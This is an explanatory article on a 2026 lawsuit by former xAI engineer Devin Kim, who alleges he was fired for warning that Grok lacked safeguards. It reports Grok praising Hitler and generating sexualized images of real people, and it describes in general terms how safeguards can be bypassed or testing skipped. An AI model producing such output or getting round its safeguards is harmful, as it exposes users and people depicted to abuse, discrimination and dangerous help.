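# Kim v. X.AI: the lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who says he was fired for warning about Grok

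## Devin Kim, xAI and the lawsuit in outline

On 9 June 2026 the engineer Devin Kim sued two of Elon Musk's companies, the artificial intelligence company xAI and its parent, the rocket maker SpaceX, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California. Kim had worked on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly warning that Grok lacked safeguards against dangerous and discriminatory uses. Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* that he is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages. Retaliation here means punishing an employee for a legally protected report or complaint.

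Kim makes these allegations in his complaint, the document that opened the lawsuit and gives his side of it. A complaint doesn't prove its allegations, and there is no reported ruling on whether Kim's are true.

### Kim's career

The fullest public account of Kim's career is *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), a press release from his current employer, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. According to the release, Kim was first an engineer at Scale AI, which labels the data other companies use to train their models. He worked there on content understanding (software that sorts material by what it contains) and trust and safety (keeping abuse, fraud and illegal content off a service). He also worked directly with teams at OpenAI and Meta on the performance and safety of their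 models.

Kim joined xAI in 2024. Reuters, summarizing the complaint, calls him one of the initial hires of that year and says he rose to a key leadership position within months. Musk had launched the company in July 2023, so CAIS's phrase "early employee" is probably the better description. CAIS says he led "post-training tooling and research infrastructure" for the Grok models.

Kim says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Ba has since left xAI too. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, writes that Ba led the company's research and safety efforts and says his departure was announced on 10 February 2026.

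CAIS named Kim its president on 2 June 2026, a week before he filed suit. Its press release described him as joining "from xAI" and did not mention how he left the company. By his own account, he had left more than eight months earlier.

### Why SpaceX is a defendant

Kim worked for xAI, though coverage of the case can give the impression that he was a SpaceX engineer. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes him as a former AI engineer at xAI. In the legal press, Berg's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (2026) and the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) do the same. The Daily Journal identifies SpaceX as xAI's parent, and SpaceX appears in the suit in that capacity.

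The confusion comes from a series of corporate changes, most of which happened after Kim's time at xAI. When Musk started xAI, he presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he had helped to found and then left. xAI later bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, and a company named XAI Holdings came to own both. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes XAI Holdings as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX.

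On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). The $1.25 trillion in headlines such as *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) is the combined value of the two companies. *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* (Asplund, 2026) puts the value of xAI alone at $250 billion in the deal, which was paid entirely in stock.

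The announcement came four to five months after the alleged firing. SpaceX did not own xAI while Kim worked there, though Musk headed both companies. California law determines whether SpaceX can still be liable as xAI's parent company.

On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote on X that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). Gizmodo (2026) reported that the company's account announced the new name on 6 July. Articles from the second half of 2026 therefore often use SpaceXAI, or simply SpaceX, to refer to the business that developed Grok and employed Kim.

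### What post-training is, and what Kim could see from there

xAI released Grok at the end of 2023. Fortune (2024) gives the company's stated purpose as "understanding the universe" and adds that Musk meant the chatbot to be "anti-woke", in answer to what he saw as the missteps of rival products.

Grok is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. This initial training gives a model knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of responding to people. If someone asks a model at this stage how to make an explosive, it may continue with instructions like those in a manual. It may also produce more questions of the same kind, because its training text includes lists of questions.

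Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into a usable assistant. It shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Developers' methods differ, but a common one starts with examples in which engineers pair a request with the answer they want, which is sometimes a refusal. The model then produces many answers to each of a large set of prompts, and people or other models score them. A training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

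The model's behavior depends heavily on what goes into this process. If nobody writes prompts about weapons, or the scorers reward every full and confident answer, the model can learn to answer questions about nerve agents fully and confidently. Scorers also commonly make the opposite mistake of rewarding refusals too freely, and the model will then turn away a biology student with an ordinary question about viruses.

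An "anti-woke" chatbot has to get its manner from the same training methods. A developer can reduce refusals on political subjects and still keep firm refusals on weapons, because these are different requests with different examples and scores. This takes care, because a crude push towards answering everything can weaken both kinds of refusal.

Safeguards are the training, filters and rules meant to stop a model from producing harmful output, and refusals learned in training are one kind. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's reply and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Rules include the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of every conversation. Developers tend to combine these safeguards because they fail in different ways. Users keep finding phrasings that get round a trained refusal, and a filter catches some of them. But a trained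 refusal takes more work to remove than a filter, which a company can switch off in an afternoon.

Developers run safety evaluations to find out whether any of this works. These evaluations test whether a model produces harmful output or has dangerous abilities. Testers might give the model several hundred dangerous requests and count how often it complies. They might also ask it to find the error in a laboratory procedure, to learn how much real help it could give someone trying to grow a pathogen. Reliable refusals matter far more for a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens than for one with little. Many developers publish their results in a model card, a report released with the model.

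"Tooling and research infrastructure" is the software that people use to do this work. In a typical laboratory, it collects the examples and scores, starts the training runs, stores successive versions of the model and runs tests on each one. CAIS does not list the systems Kim was responsible for. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, Kim told the New York City Council in October 2026 that he had directly built systems used for Grok's training and development.

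Someone in that job is well placed to notice safety problems. He can see whether the training data contain examples of refusals, which tests the researchers run on a new version, and how it scores. The people who maintain the testing software are also among the first to know if nobody ever asks for a weapons test.

Kim might not see every safeguard. Another team may run the filters on the finished product. Managers may hire an outside firm to test a model on the firm's own equipment, or hold back a release without telling the engineers why. If the description of Kim's job is right, he should be a strong witness on how xAI trained Grok and on the tests that went through his own systems, but a weaker one on whether the company had other protections.

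### Kim's interests and the CAIS connection

Kim stands to gain money if he wins. He may also have gained some leverage by filing three days before the date set for SpaceX's stock market debut. The Daily Journal said the debut was expected to raise about $75 billion, a record, and a company about to sell that many shares has good reason to avoid headlines about weapons and fired engineers. Neither the money nor the timing is much evidence for or against his allegations.

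His position at CAIS gives him a more lasting interest. As president, he leads its research mission and strategy and its dealings with policymakers, and the organization exists to persuade people that AI carries grave risks. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed its May 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A court finding that a leading developer fired a man for raising safety concerns would help that cause and Kim's standing within it.

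CAIS created the role of president in 2026, and Kim says he gave his warnings in 2025 or before, so the job is a poor explanation for the warnings, if he gave them. The job could well affect how he describes them now, which is a reason to give more weight to any messages from before September 2025 than to what he has said since.

CAIS also has a link to the company its president is suing. Its founder and executive director, Dan Hendrycks, became xAI's safety adviser in July 2023, the month the company launched, as Peters and Roth (2023) reported in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. According to a TIME profile that year, the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, had warned that a new Musk company would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned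 to approach safety, and that exchange led to his recruitment. He told TIME that he stood by the warning, and that Musk had agreed at their first meeting that "we should not try to win the extinction race". He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest.

It is unclear whether Hendrycks still advises xAI. The latest dated confirmation is a contributor's page for a conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), which lists him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025 on the same terms. When CAIS announced Kim's appointment in June 2026, it described Hendrycks only as its executive director.

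Hendrycks, who now runs CAIS with Kim, was advising xAI on safety for at least part of Kim's time there. This makes it harder to dismiss CAIS as an outside group that opposed xAI from the start. It also raises the question of what, if anything, Hendrycks knew about Kim's complaints at the time. In Reuters' summary of the suit, which does not mention Hendrycks, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba flouted his directions.

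Scale AI, Kim's former employer, is another link between Kim and Hendrycks, though a slight one. Hendrycks also became an adviser there in November 2024, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Kim joined xAI that year, and the two men may not have met at either company.

### Timeline

Since filing suit, Kim has repeated his account outside court. The New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI to testify at a hearing on AI safety on 5 October 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath (Stan, *'These firms owe it to the public'*, 2026). SpaceX missed the previous hearing but appeared on 16 October (CBS News, *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, 2026). Kim testified the same day.

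| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | CAIS publishes its statement on the risk of extinction from AI | TIME |
| July 2023 | Musk launches xAI; Hendrycks becomes its safety adviser | TIME; Peters and Roth |
| Late 2023 | xAI releases Grok | Fortune |
| 2024 | Kim joins xAI and wins promotion within months | Reuters |
| November 2024 | Hendrycks becomes an adviser to Scale AI | Goldman |
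| February 2025 | xAI launches Grok 3 | Asplund |
| July 2025 | xAI launches Grok 4 | Asplund |
| September 2025 | Ba fires Kim, by Kim's account, shortly before a planned safety presentation | Reuters |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX announces its acquisition of xAI | Tamsut |
| 10 February 2026 | Ba announces his departure from xAI | Nolan |
| 6 May 2026 | Musk says xAI will cease to be a separate company | Xinhua |
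| 2 June 2026 | CAIS names Kim its president | Center for AI Safety |
| 9 June 2026 | Kim sues xAI and SpaceX | Berg |
| June 2026 | SpaceX becomes a publicly traded company | Gizmodo |
| 6 July 2026 | xAI takes the name SpaceXAI | Gizmodo |
| 16 October 2026 | Kim and a SpaceX manager testify to the New York City Council | Kang |
| December 2026 | Kim's allegations remain unproved, with no reported ruling on the merits | |

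## What the complaint says Kim warned about and how he was dismissed

Kim accuses xAI of firing him to stop his warnings about Grok. The complaint, as quoted by Reuters, says he told xAI that its neglect of AI safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Some of the warnings have been reported in much more detail than others.

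The news site TechCrunch, which viewed the complaint, gives the fullest account of it. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) quotes several passages and gives approximate dates for the last weeks of Kim's employment. Almost no earlier events have reported dates.

According to Bloomberg, Kim says that before he joined xAI, he spoke with executives about the risks of fast-improving AI and "sought to understand xAI's approach to safety and risk mitigation". Candidates for AI jobs often ask such questions, and asking them is not the same as making a complaint. But if those executives remember the conversation, xAI will find it hard to argue that Kim took up safety only after he had lost his job.

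### Discrimination, political bias and misinformation

Kim's most concrete warning is about race. He says that while working on a project, he found that Grok "tended to discriminate against ..." and favored others. Bloomberg reported that he flagged this to his supervisors "in various reports". If those reports were in writing, xAI should still have them, and they would show what he said and when.

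Engineers usually look for this kind of bias with matched prompts. They might ask a model to assess two job applicants with identical records but names that suggest different races, then repeat this thousands of times with other names and jobs. A consistent gap in the scores is evidence of discrimination. Bloomberg does not report what method Kim used, which groups Grok favored or how large the gap was. A slight gap in an artificial test is much less alarming than a large one in a tool that employers already use.

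In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". After that, Kim's lawyers say in a passage Bellan quotes, Kim "worked to re-evaluate Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies". The word "re-evaluate" suggests that somebody at xAI had evaluated those things before, though Bellan doesn't report who did or what they found.

The lawyers go further and write that Grok "proved Mr. Kim right" with the Hitler episode. That can be true only if he warned xAI before July 2025, and none of the reports gives a date for his finding about race. He may have made it while working on the re-evaluation. If so, he was telling supervisors about a problem that millions of people had just read about, and his warnings don't show foresight. They could still be the reason he was dismissed about two months later.

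The press accounts also don't describe what Kim wanted done about the bias. He could have asked for anything from a few hundred new training examples to a delayed release. A manager who refuses a delay may only be weighing one risk against another, but it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse the examples.

Of the warnings attributed to Kim, the one about misinformation has the least supporting detail. The Daily Journal lists it with discrimination and dangerous weapons among the risks he raised with company leaders, without giving an example, date or recipient. Reuters, Bloomberg and TechCrunch leave it out of their summaries. It may be a minor item in the complaint, or the Daily Journal's term for what the other outlets call political bias.

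### Bombs and biological weapons

Kim says he was also concerned that Grok could guide users in making bombs or biological weapons, according to Bloomberg. In October 2026, he testified to the New York City Council that he had "raised concerns that Grok could help in the creation of bombs and biological weapons" (quoted by Kang). Both accounts come from Kim, so the second doesn't corroborate the first.

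A developer can find out whether a model will explain how to make a crude bomb by giving it a list of dangerous requests. Testing for help with biological weapons is harder, because the published facts are only part of what an attacker needs. The attacker also has to obtain the organism, keep it alive, grow enough of it and spread it, and much of that depends on laboratory skill that textbooks convey badly. To find out whether a model makes up for missing skill, a developer needs specialists to judge its advice, or a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. Either costs far more than a list of requests, and a company in a hurry is more likely to skip it.

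The press accounts don't mention Kim asking for either kind of test. They describe this warning entirely in terms of what Grok could do, and none describes Kim asking Grok for weapons instructions and getting them.

An engineer who can see that nobody has tested a model's knowledge of pathogens has good reason to object before anyone finds a bad answer. But the only evidence of Kim's weapons warning may be messages and meetings in which he raised the subject, whereas there should be test results for the racial bias. No report gives a date for any of those messages or meetings.

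### Testing and safeguards

Kim also warned more generally that xAI did too little to find or prevent dangerous behavior of any kind. Reuters reported that Kim says he became a target because he tried to place "guardrails" on Grok's development, and that Ba rejected his insistence on safety mechanisms. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), he argued that xAI was moving too quickly and giving safety testing too little weight. eWeek's account relies on TechCrunch's, so it provides little independent confirmation. None of these outlets names a particular filter, test or rule that Kim proposed and Ba refused.

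Kim testified to the New York City Council that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The figure probably refers to people who trained Grok to behave safely, so it may leave out people who built filters, ran tests or handled abuse on the finished product. Kim also worked at xAI for about a year, and the number of staff must have changed in that time. But if the figure is roughly right for any month of that period, xAI had assigned a very small team to teach Grok what to refuse. Staff lists from that period would show whether the figure is accurate.

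Kim made a more serious accusation at the same hearing. Kang, citing a report by the local broadcaster PIX11, writes that Kim claimed the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. Pressuring an engineer to bypass an existing protection is worse than refusing to build a new one, and harder to explain as a matter of priorities. But "bypass" could mean anything from switching off a filter for users to skipping a step in an internal checklist so that a model could be released on time. Reuters, Bloomberg and TechCrunch did not mention the claim in their June accounts of the complaint.

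### Sexualized images

None of the press accounts of the lawsuit or the testimony attributes to Kim a warning about sexualized images. Readers could easily think he gave one, because his lawyers mention the scandal over people using Grok to undress others in photographs and then write, in a passage Bloomberg quotes, that his concerns were "not only well-grounded but proved remarkably prescient".

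The images flooded X a few months after Kim left. His reported warnings were about discrimination, misinformation, weapons and testing. A model's knowledge of explosives has little to do with what an image generator will make from a photograph of a stranger. "Prescient" is too strong a word, and the lawyers have a point only about the general warning, since a company that tests too little will miss many kinds of failure, including ones no critic has thought of.

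### Why Kim blames Ba and not Musk

Kim doesn't blame Musk, though he is suing two of Musk's companies. He says Musk directed xAI to follow the law and set up appropriate safety testing, and that Ba ignored those directions. Bellan reports that Kim's lawyers portray Ba as vehemently opposed to safety measures and intent on making xAI the first company to reach superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability. Ba did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The reports name only xAI and SpaceX as defendants, so Kim does not appear to be suing Ba.

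This account may be accurate, and it also helps Kim. If Musk ordered the testing Kim pressed for, Kim was carrying out company policy, and xAI can't easily describe him as refusing to accept a decision from the top. Blaming Ba alone also gives Musk less reason to fight the case personally, and Musk's testimony could help Kim.

If Musk wanted proper testing, Kim could have gone to him, and Musk could have stopped or reversed the dismissal. Perhaps Musk never knew. Kim was about to give his presentation to company leaders, and if Musk was due to attend, Ba had a motive to prevent the presentation. No report lists who was due to attend.

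The value of Musk's directions as evidence depends on what they were, but here too the reports are vague, giving neither a date nor the wording. A general instruction to obey the law would be weak evidence, because any chief executive would give one. If Musk sent Ba a message ordering a test for biological weapons before a particular release, and Ba released the model without one, Kim would have a far stronger case than if Musk once said in a meeting that safety was important.

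### Grok Code 1

The one episode in which Musk reportedly stepped in concerns a model that Kim's lawyers call Grok Code 1. They allege that "in or around August 2025" Ba tried to get round EU safety regulations by misrepresenting aspects of the model "in order to avoid legally required testing", and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene". They probably mean Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software that xAI released at the end of that month. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models had just begun to apply.

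This is the most precisely dated accusation against Ba, but it lacks important details. The passage Bellan quotes doesn't identify the people Ba allegedly misled. They could have been EU officials, xAI's own lawyers or Musk, and deceiving a regulator is much more serious than giving colleagues a slanted description. It is also unclear what Ba misstated and what Musk did about it. Musk may have ordered the tests, held back the release or just had someone correct a document.

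How Musk found out matters most for Kim's own claim. If Kim told him, Ba had a new reason to resent Kim a few weeks before dismissing him. If somebody else did, the episode is some evidence of Ba's attitude to safety rules but very little evidence of why Kim lost his job. Bellan does not report that Kim objected at the time.

The lawyers add that Ba "indicated" he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. "Indicated" could mean that Ba said this outright or that Kim inferred it from how Ba handled the release.

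### "AI will kill us all anyway"

Ba allegedly told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway". Bloomberg and TechCrunch both took the remark from the complaint, and it became one of the most repeated details of the case. Neither reports when or where Ba allegedly said it, or mentions anyone else who heard it.

Kim told the council a longer version in October. Kang quotes Kim as saying that his boss called the effort to make AI safe "useless" because AI would kill everyone anyway. The Korea Daily published Kang's article in both Korean and English, and the quotation may have been translated from English into Korean and back, so its exact wording is uncertain, though the meaning is the same in both languages.

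If Ba meant it seriously, he was telling an employee that precautions were pointless, which would partly explain why he rejected them. But people who work on AI often make grim jokes about extinction, including those who spend their careers trying to prevent it. Whether Ba was joking depends on what Kim had just asked for. The remark would mean almost nothing at the end of a late dinner, but if Ba made it in reply to a request for a weapons test and then refused the test, he was giving his reason.

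### The dismissal

Kim says he planned to give a presentation during the week of 15 September 2025. Bellan writes that he was going to present his "findings", while Reuters and Bloomberg describe a talk to company leadership about AI safety. The talk may have been about the results of the re-evaluation that followed the Hitler episode, or about all his complaints. The reports don't describe the slides or identify who had asked for the talk.

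According to Kim, Ba then called him into a meeting and told him that they should go their "separate ways". The reports place the meeting shortly before the presentation but don't give the day. By Kim's account, he never gave the presentation.

According to Bellan, Ba gave no "satisfactory reason" for firing Kim. eWeek reported this as the lack of a clear explanation, but a reason can be clear and still not satisfy the person fired. If Ba did give a reason, such as poor performance or a reorganization of the team, xAI will presumably rely on it, and Kim will have to persuade the court that it was a pretext. If Ba gave none, any explanation xAI offers now will look like one its lawyers came up with after the firing.

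Kim's lawyers say Ba wanted to "silence his repeated complaints about AI safety and biases". The timing is consistent with that, but it would be stronger evidence if Kim could show that Ba knew about the presentation when he called the meeting, which the press accounts don't directly establish.

On 3 October 2025 Kim announced on X that September had been his last month at xAI. The lines that Bellan quotes are cheerful and mention neither safety nor a dismissal. Kim wrote that he had led research tooling, where his team built "some of the world's best systems to accelerate Grok's development". xAI's lawyers could present the post to a jury as evidence that he was content when he left. It is weak evidence, because people who need another job tend to keep such posts friendly, and departing employees sometimes sign agreements not to criticize the company.

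### What Kim is asking for

According to Bellan, Kim wants compensatory damages for what he lost and punitive damages, which are added to punish especially bad conduct. He also wants a declaratory judgment, a formal statement by the court that xAI and SpaceX acted unlawfully.

Compensatory damages could be large if Kim lost shares. AI companies commonly pay engineers partly in stock that they earn by staying, so being fired can cost them much more than their salary. SpaceX bought xAI less than five months after Kim left, at a price that valued xAI's shares highly. Reuters, Bloomberg and TechCrunch do not report what happened to his equity.

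None of the relief described in these reports would require xAI to change Grok or add any tests.

### What could confirm the allegations

A lawyer who signs a complaint in California certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation. A careful lawyer would therefore not invent claims outright, but may rely mainly on the client's memory and has no duty to include facts that help the other side. California law also generally shields statements in a lawsuit from defamation claims, so Ba could not easily sue Kim over the remark about AI killing everyone. But the complaint commits Kim to a detailed account that xAI can check against its own records.

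The company has most of those records. Kim can get them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath.

| Allegation | Reported date | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim reported racial discrimination by Grok | None | His reports to supervisors; stored test results |
| Kim warned about bombs and biological weapons | None | Messages, meeting notes, colleagues who heard him |
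| Three of 200 technical staff worked on safety training | During Kim's employment | Staff lists and job descriptions |
| Musk directed xAI to test properly | None | Musk's messages to Ba; Musk's testimony |
| Ba misrepresented Grok Code 1 | Around August 2025 | Drafts and release records; messages about Musk's intervention |
| Ba said AI would kill everyone anyway | None | A written message or another listener |
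| Kim was about to present on safety | Week of 15 September 2025 | Calendar invitation, slides, invited leaders |
| Ba dismissed Kim to silence him | September 2025 | Ba's messages before the meeting; personnel records |

Witnesses may be easier to find than in most disputes of this kind. Bloomberg reported that Musk is the only founder still at xAI and that dozens of its engineers and specialists have also left. Former employees no longer depend on xAI for promotion, though some may hold SpaceX shares or have signed confidentiality agreements.

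Ba's motive will be the hardest to prove, because managers seldom write down that they are firing someone for complaining. Kim will probably have to rely on the order of events. A message showing that Ba learned of the presentation and called the meeting the next day would greatly help his case, while a note from early August recording a decision to replace Kim for reasons unrelated to safety would seriously weaken it.

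## What xAI and SpaceX have said, and where the case stands

xAI, SpaceX, Musk and Ba had made no reported statement on Kim's allegations by 6 December 2026. The companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit in June. They had still not commented when 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's article, appeared on 11 June. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public that week, and American securities rules limit what a company can safely say at such a time, so its silence then isn't evidence that it had no answer.

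Press coverage also describes no answer, motion or ruling in the case, but the companies have probably filed something by now. California's court rules give a plaintiff 60 days to deliver the complaint to the defendants, who normally have another 30 days to respond. Since the complaint was filed on 9 June, the response would have been due by early September, unless the two sides agreed on more time. Reporters seldom cover routine filings, so the court's docket is a much better guide to the state of the case than the news.

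The nearest thing to a company response came in October 2026, when a SpaceX manager testified to the New York City Council.

### The New York City Council hearing

The council was examining the risks of AI in general, and it had to press SpaceX to take part. On 28 September, Speaker Julie Menin and the council's general counsel subpoenaed Musk and SpaceX's AI unit, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC. The subpoena required Musk or another representative to testify on 5 October. *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reported that Menin had never used the council's subpoena power before.

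The New York City Council had convened all 51 members for the October hearing, according to its *Press Releases*. Four other AI companies sent witnesses, but SpaceX did not, which Menin called a "direct violation of the subpoena". SpaceX agreed to appear only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceX's senior manager for global government affairs, testified by video on 16 October to the council's Committee on Technology. Kim testified at the same hearing and repeated his warnings about bombs and biological weapons. He also told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX* (2026), a Spanish-language report from the news agency EFE. The June reports of his complaint don't contain that claim.

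The claim is about what xAI allowed, and the report does not say that Kim objected to it while he worked there. The report also does not say whether the policy allowed nude pictures only of invented adults or also of real people who had not agreed, which would be a very different decision.

In her main exchange with Castillo Madrid, which was also about images, Menin said she had used Grok to create a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible if Grok had "strict controls". Castillo Madrid answered that her safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to the council's news release, which The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026) quotes. Calibre800 adds that when Menin made the image, Grok offered her options for making it more sexual. Menin's experiment is evidence about Grok's image controls in October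 2026, more than a year after Kim left.

### The question about Kim's dismissal

When council members asked about Kim's firing, Castillo Madrid said "I do not know about that incident", according to Kang, whose wording may again be a translation. BKReader reported that Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of his firing and of the allegations he had raised.

According to Kang, Menin told reporters after the hearing, "I believe she [Castillo Madrid] is lying even under oath". Calibre800 reports a milder version, in which Menin said that Castillo Madrid had avoided the question and that her testimony was not credible. Perjury, unlike avoiding a question, is a crime, and it requires a witness to swear to something she does not believe. The hearing reports give no evidence from Menin about what Castillo Madrid knew, and they mention neither a referral to prosecutors nor a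 reply from SpaceX.

Castillo Madrid may well have known nothing about the firing itself, since she works in government affairs and Kim lost his job at xAI months before SpaceX bought it. It is harder to believe that she hadn't heard of his allegations, because her employer was a defendant, national news outlets had covered the suit in June, and Kim was a witness at the hearing she had agreed to attend. She may have meant that she had no first-hand knowledge, which would make her answer true but evasive. Witnesses who want to stay out of a lawsuit usually say they can't discuss pending litigation, and it is odd that she apparently didn't.

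Either way, her answer was not a denial, and SpaceX can still dispute or accept any part of Kim's account. Kim's lawyers can get a more useful witness than the council did. California's rules let them name a subject, such as his dismissal, and require the company to produce the person most qualified to testify about it. That person can't just claim not to know what is in the company's files.

Menin had her own reasons to be hard on SpaceX. She sponsors Introduction 2605, which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies that break the law, and the example of a fired engineer and an evasive company helps her argue for it. The committee's chair, Carmen De La Rosa, said that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions", including some about whistleblower protections. The Riverdale Press applies the remark to SpaceX in its headline, but in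 the article De La Rosa seems to be talking about the whole industry. She said the committee would follow up with letters and more legislation. None of this legislation would decide Kim's claim, which rests on California law.

### What Kim's testimony adds to his complaint

Lawyers wrote the complaint, but Kim told the story himself at the hearing. That ties him personally to claims that a reader of the complaint might attribute to his lawyers' drafting. Reports of the hearing say that Castillo Madrid was under oath but don't say whether Kim was. If Kim was, he risked prosecution for any deliberate lie.

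But council members asked the questions, and the other side's lawyers cannot cross-examine at a council hearing. There are no reports that Kim produced messages or test results, or that a former colleague backed him up.

At a trial, Kim's statements at the hearing could help the companies more than they help him. The companies' lawyers could quote any that conflict with his later evidence, while hearsay rules would generally prevent Kim from using them to prove his claims. The statements most open to challenge are those with checkable details, such as his figure for the number of employees who worked on AI safety training.

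### Challenging the complaint

The companies can file a demurrer, California's term for a request to throw out a case without disputing the plaintiff's facts. The judge would assume that everything in Kim's complaint is true and decide whether the law would then give him a remedy. If Ba's alleged remark about AI killing everyone matters to a claim, the judge would have to assume Ba made it.

xAI's most obvious argument would be that Kim warned about bad things Grok might do, and that the law protects reports of illegal conduct, not disagreements about how much testing is enough. Kim's lawyers seem to have prepared for this. According to 凤凰网科技, the complaint names several areas of law that xAI may have broken, including consumer protection, unfair business practices and the regulation of weapons and explosives.

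SpaceX can also argue that it isn't liable because it neither employed Kim nor owned xAI when he lost his job. A parent company isn't automatically liable for its subsidiary's actions, especially those from before the purchase. But Musk has since said that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company. A business that absorbs another can take on its debts, including those from lawsuits, so the argument depends on how SpaceX carried out the change.

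Winning a demurrer would often delay the case by only a few months, because judges usually let a plaintiff correct a first complaint. If the companies lost, the judge would have ruled only that Kim's allegations, if true, support a legal claim, without deciding whether they are true.

### Arbitration

Arbitration would replace the jury with a private arbitrator, often a retired judge, and rights of appeal would be very limited. Kim could still win the same kinds of damages. But most of the documents and testimony would probably never become public, so outsiders would learn less about what xAI tested in 2025.

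Press accounts don't say whether Kim signed an arbitration agreement. Technology companies often ask new employees to sign one, and California employers can make signing a condition of the job. Kim's lawsuit is only weak evidence that he didn't sign one, because employees with such agreements often sue in court anyway and wait to see whether the company objects. A company can lose its right to arbitration if it litigates for months before asking for it.

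Kim's shares could complicate this, because companies usually grant stock under a separate contract, which can have its own rules for disputes. The law firm blog post *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* says Kim alleges he forfeited equity compensation when he was fired.

SpaceX has tried to hold at least one employee to an arbitration agreement. In January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a federal court in California refused to order arbitration of a female security manager's claims of sexual harassment, gender discrimination and retaliation. A federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment stay in court even if they had agreed to arbitrate. The judge found that her other claims were intertwined with the harassment claims, so the whole case stayed in court, even though her agreement had a delegation clause, which leaves disputes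 about the agreement itself to the arbitrator.

That ruling helps Kim very little. None of the reports of his complaint mentions sexual harassment, so he probably can't use the law that protected her. If anything, the ruling is a bad sign for him, because she needed a special statute to defeat the agreement. But he worked for xAI when it was a separate company, and xAI may have used quite different contracts.

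xAI lost an arbitration dispute of its own on 22 October 2026, this time with a customer. Devin Rose had opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and later paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. He says xAI renewed the subscription without making clear that it would, and charged him for three more months. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that xAI pointed to the arbitration clause in its terms of service. Judge Noël Wise ruled that Rose had never agreed to it. The notice about the terms was at the very bottom of the sign-up screen, below the buttons, and a user who had already chosen to sign up by email had no reason to read on. The page didn't ask users to tick a box or otherwise accept the terms.

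An employee, by contrast, typically gets the agreement as a separate document and signs it by name, which makes it hard to argue that he never noticed it. Kim would have a better chance if he could show that the agreement was unfair. California courts can refuse to enforce an agreement that is badly one-sided, for example because it makes the employee arbitrate his claims but lets the company take its own to court.

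### Moving the case to another court

xAI has also tried to move lawsuits out of California, without much success in the reported cases. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided on 13 August 2026, another judge in the same federal district found that the same sign-up screen did not bind a Grok user to a forum selection clause, which fixes the courts where a customer may sue. Judge Wise adopted that reasoning in Rose's case. In a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, a federal judge in California declined to pause the suit or transfer it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

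Those suits were in federal court, where a judge can transfer a case to a federal court in another state. Kim sued in a California state court, which can't transfer a case to Texas. It can only pause or dismiss the suit on the ground that another place would be more suitable, which would be hard to argue about a firing in California. The companies could first try to move the case to federal court. For claims under state law, that generally requires that Kim not be a citizen of the same state as either company.

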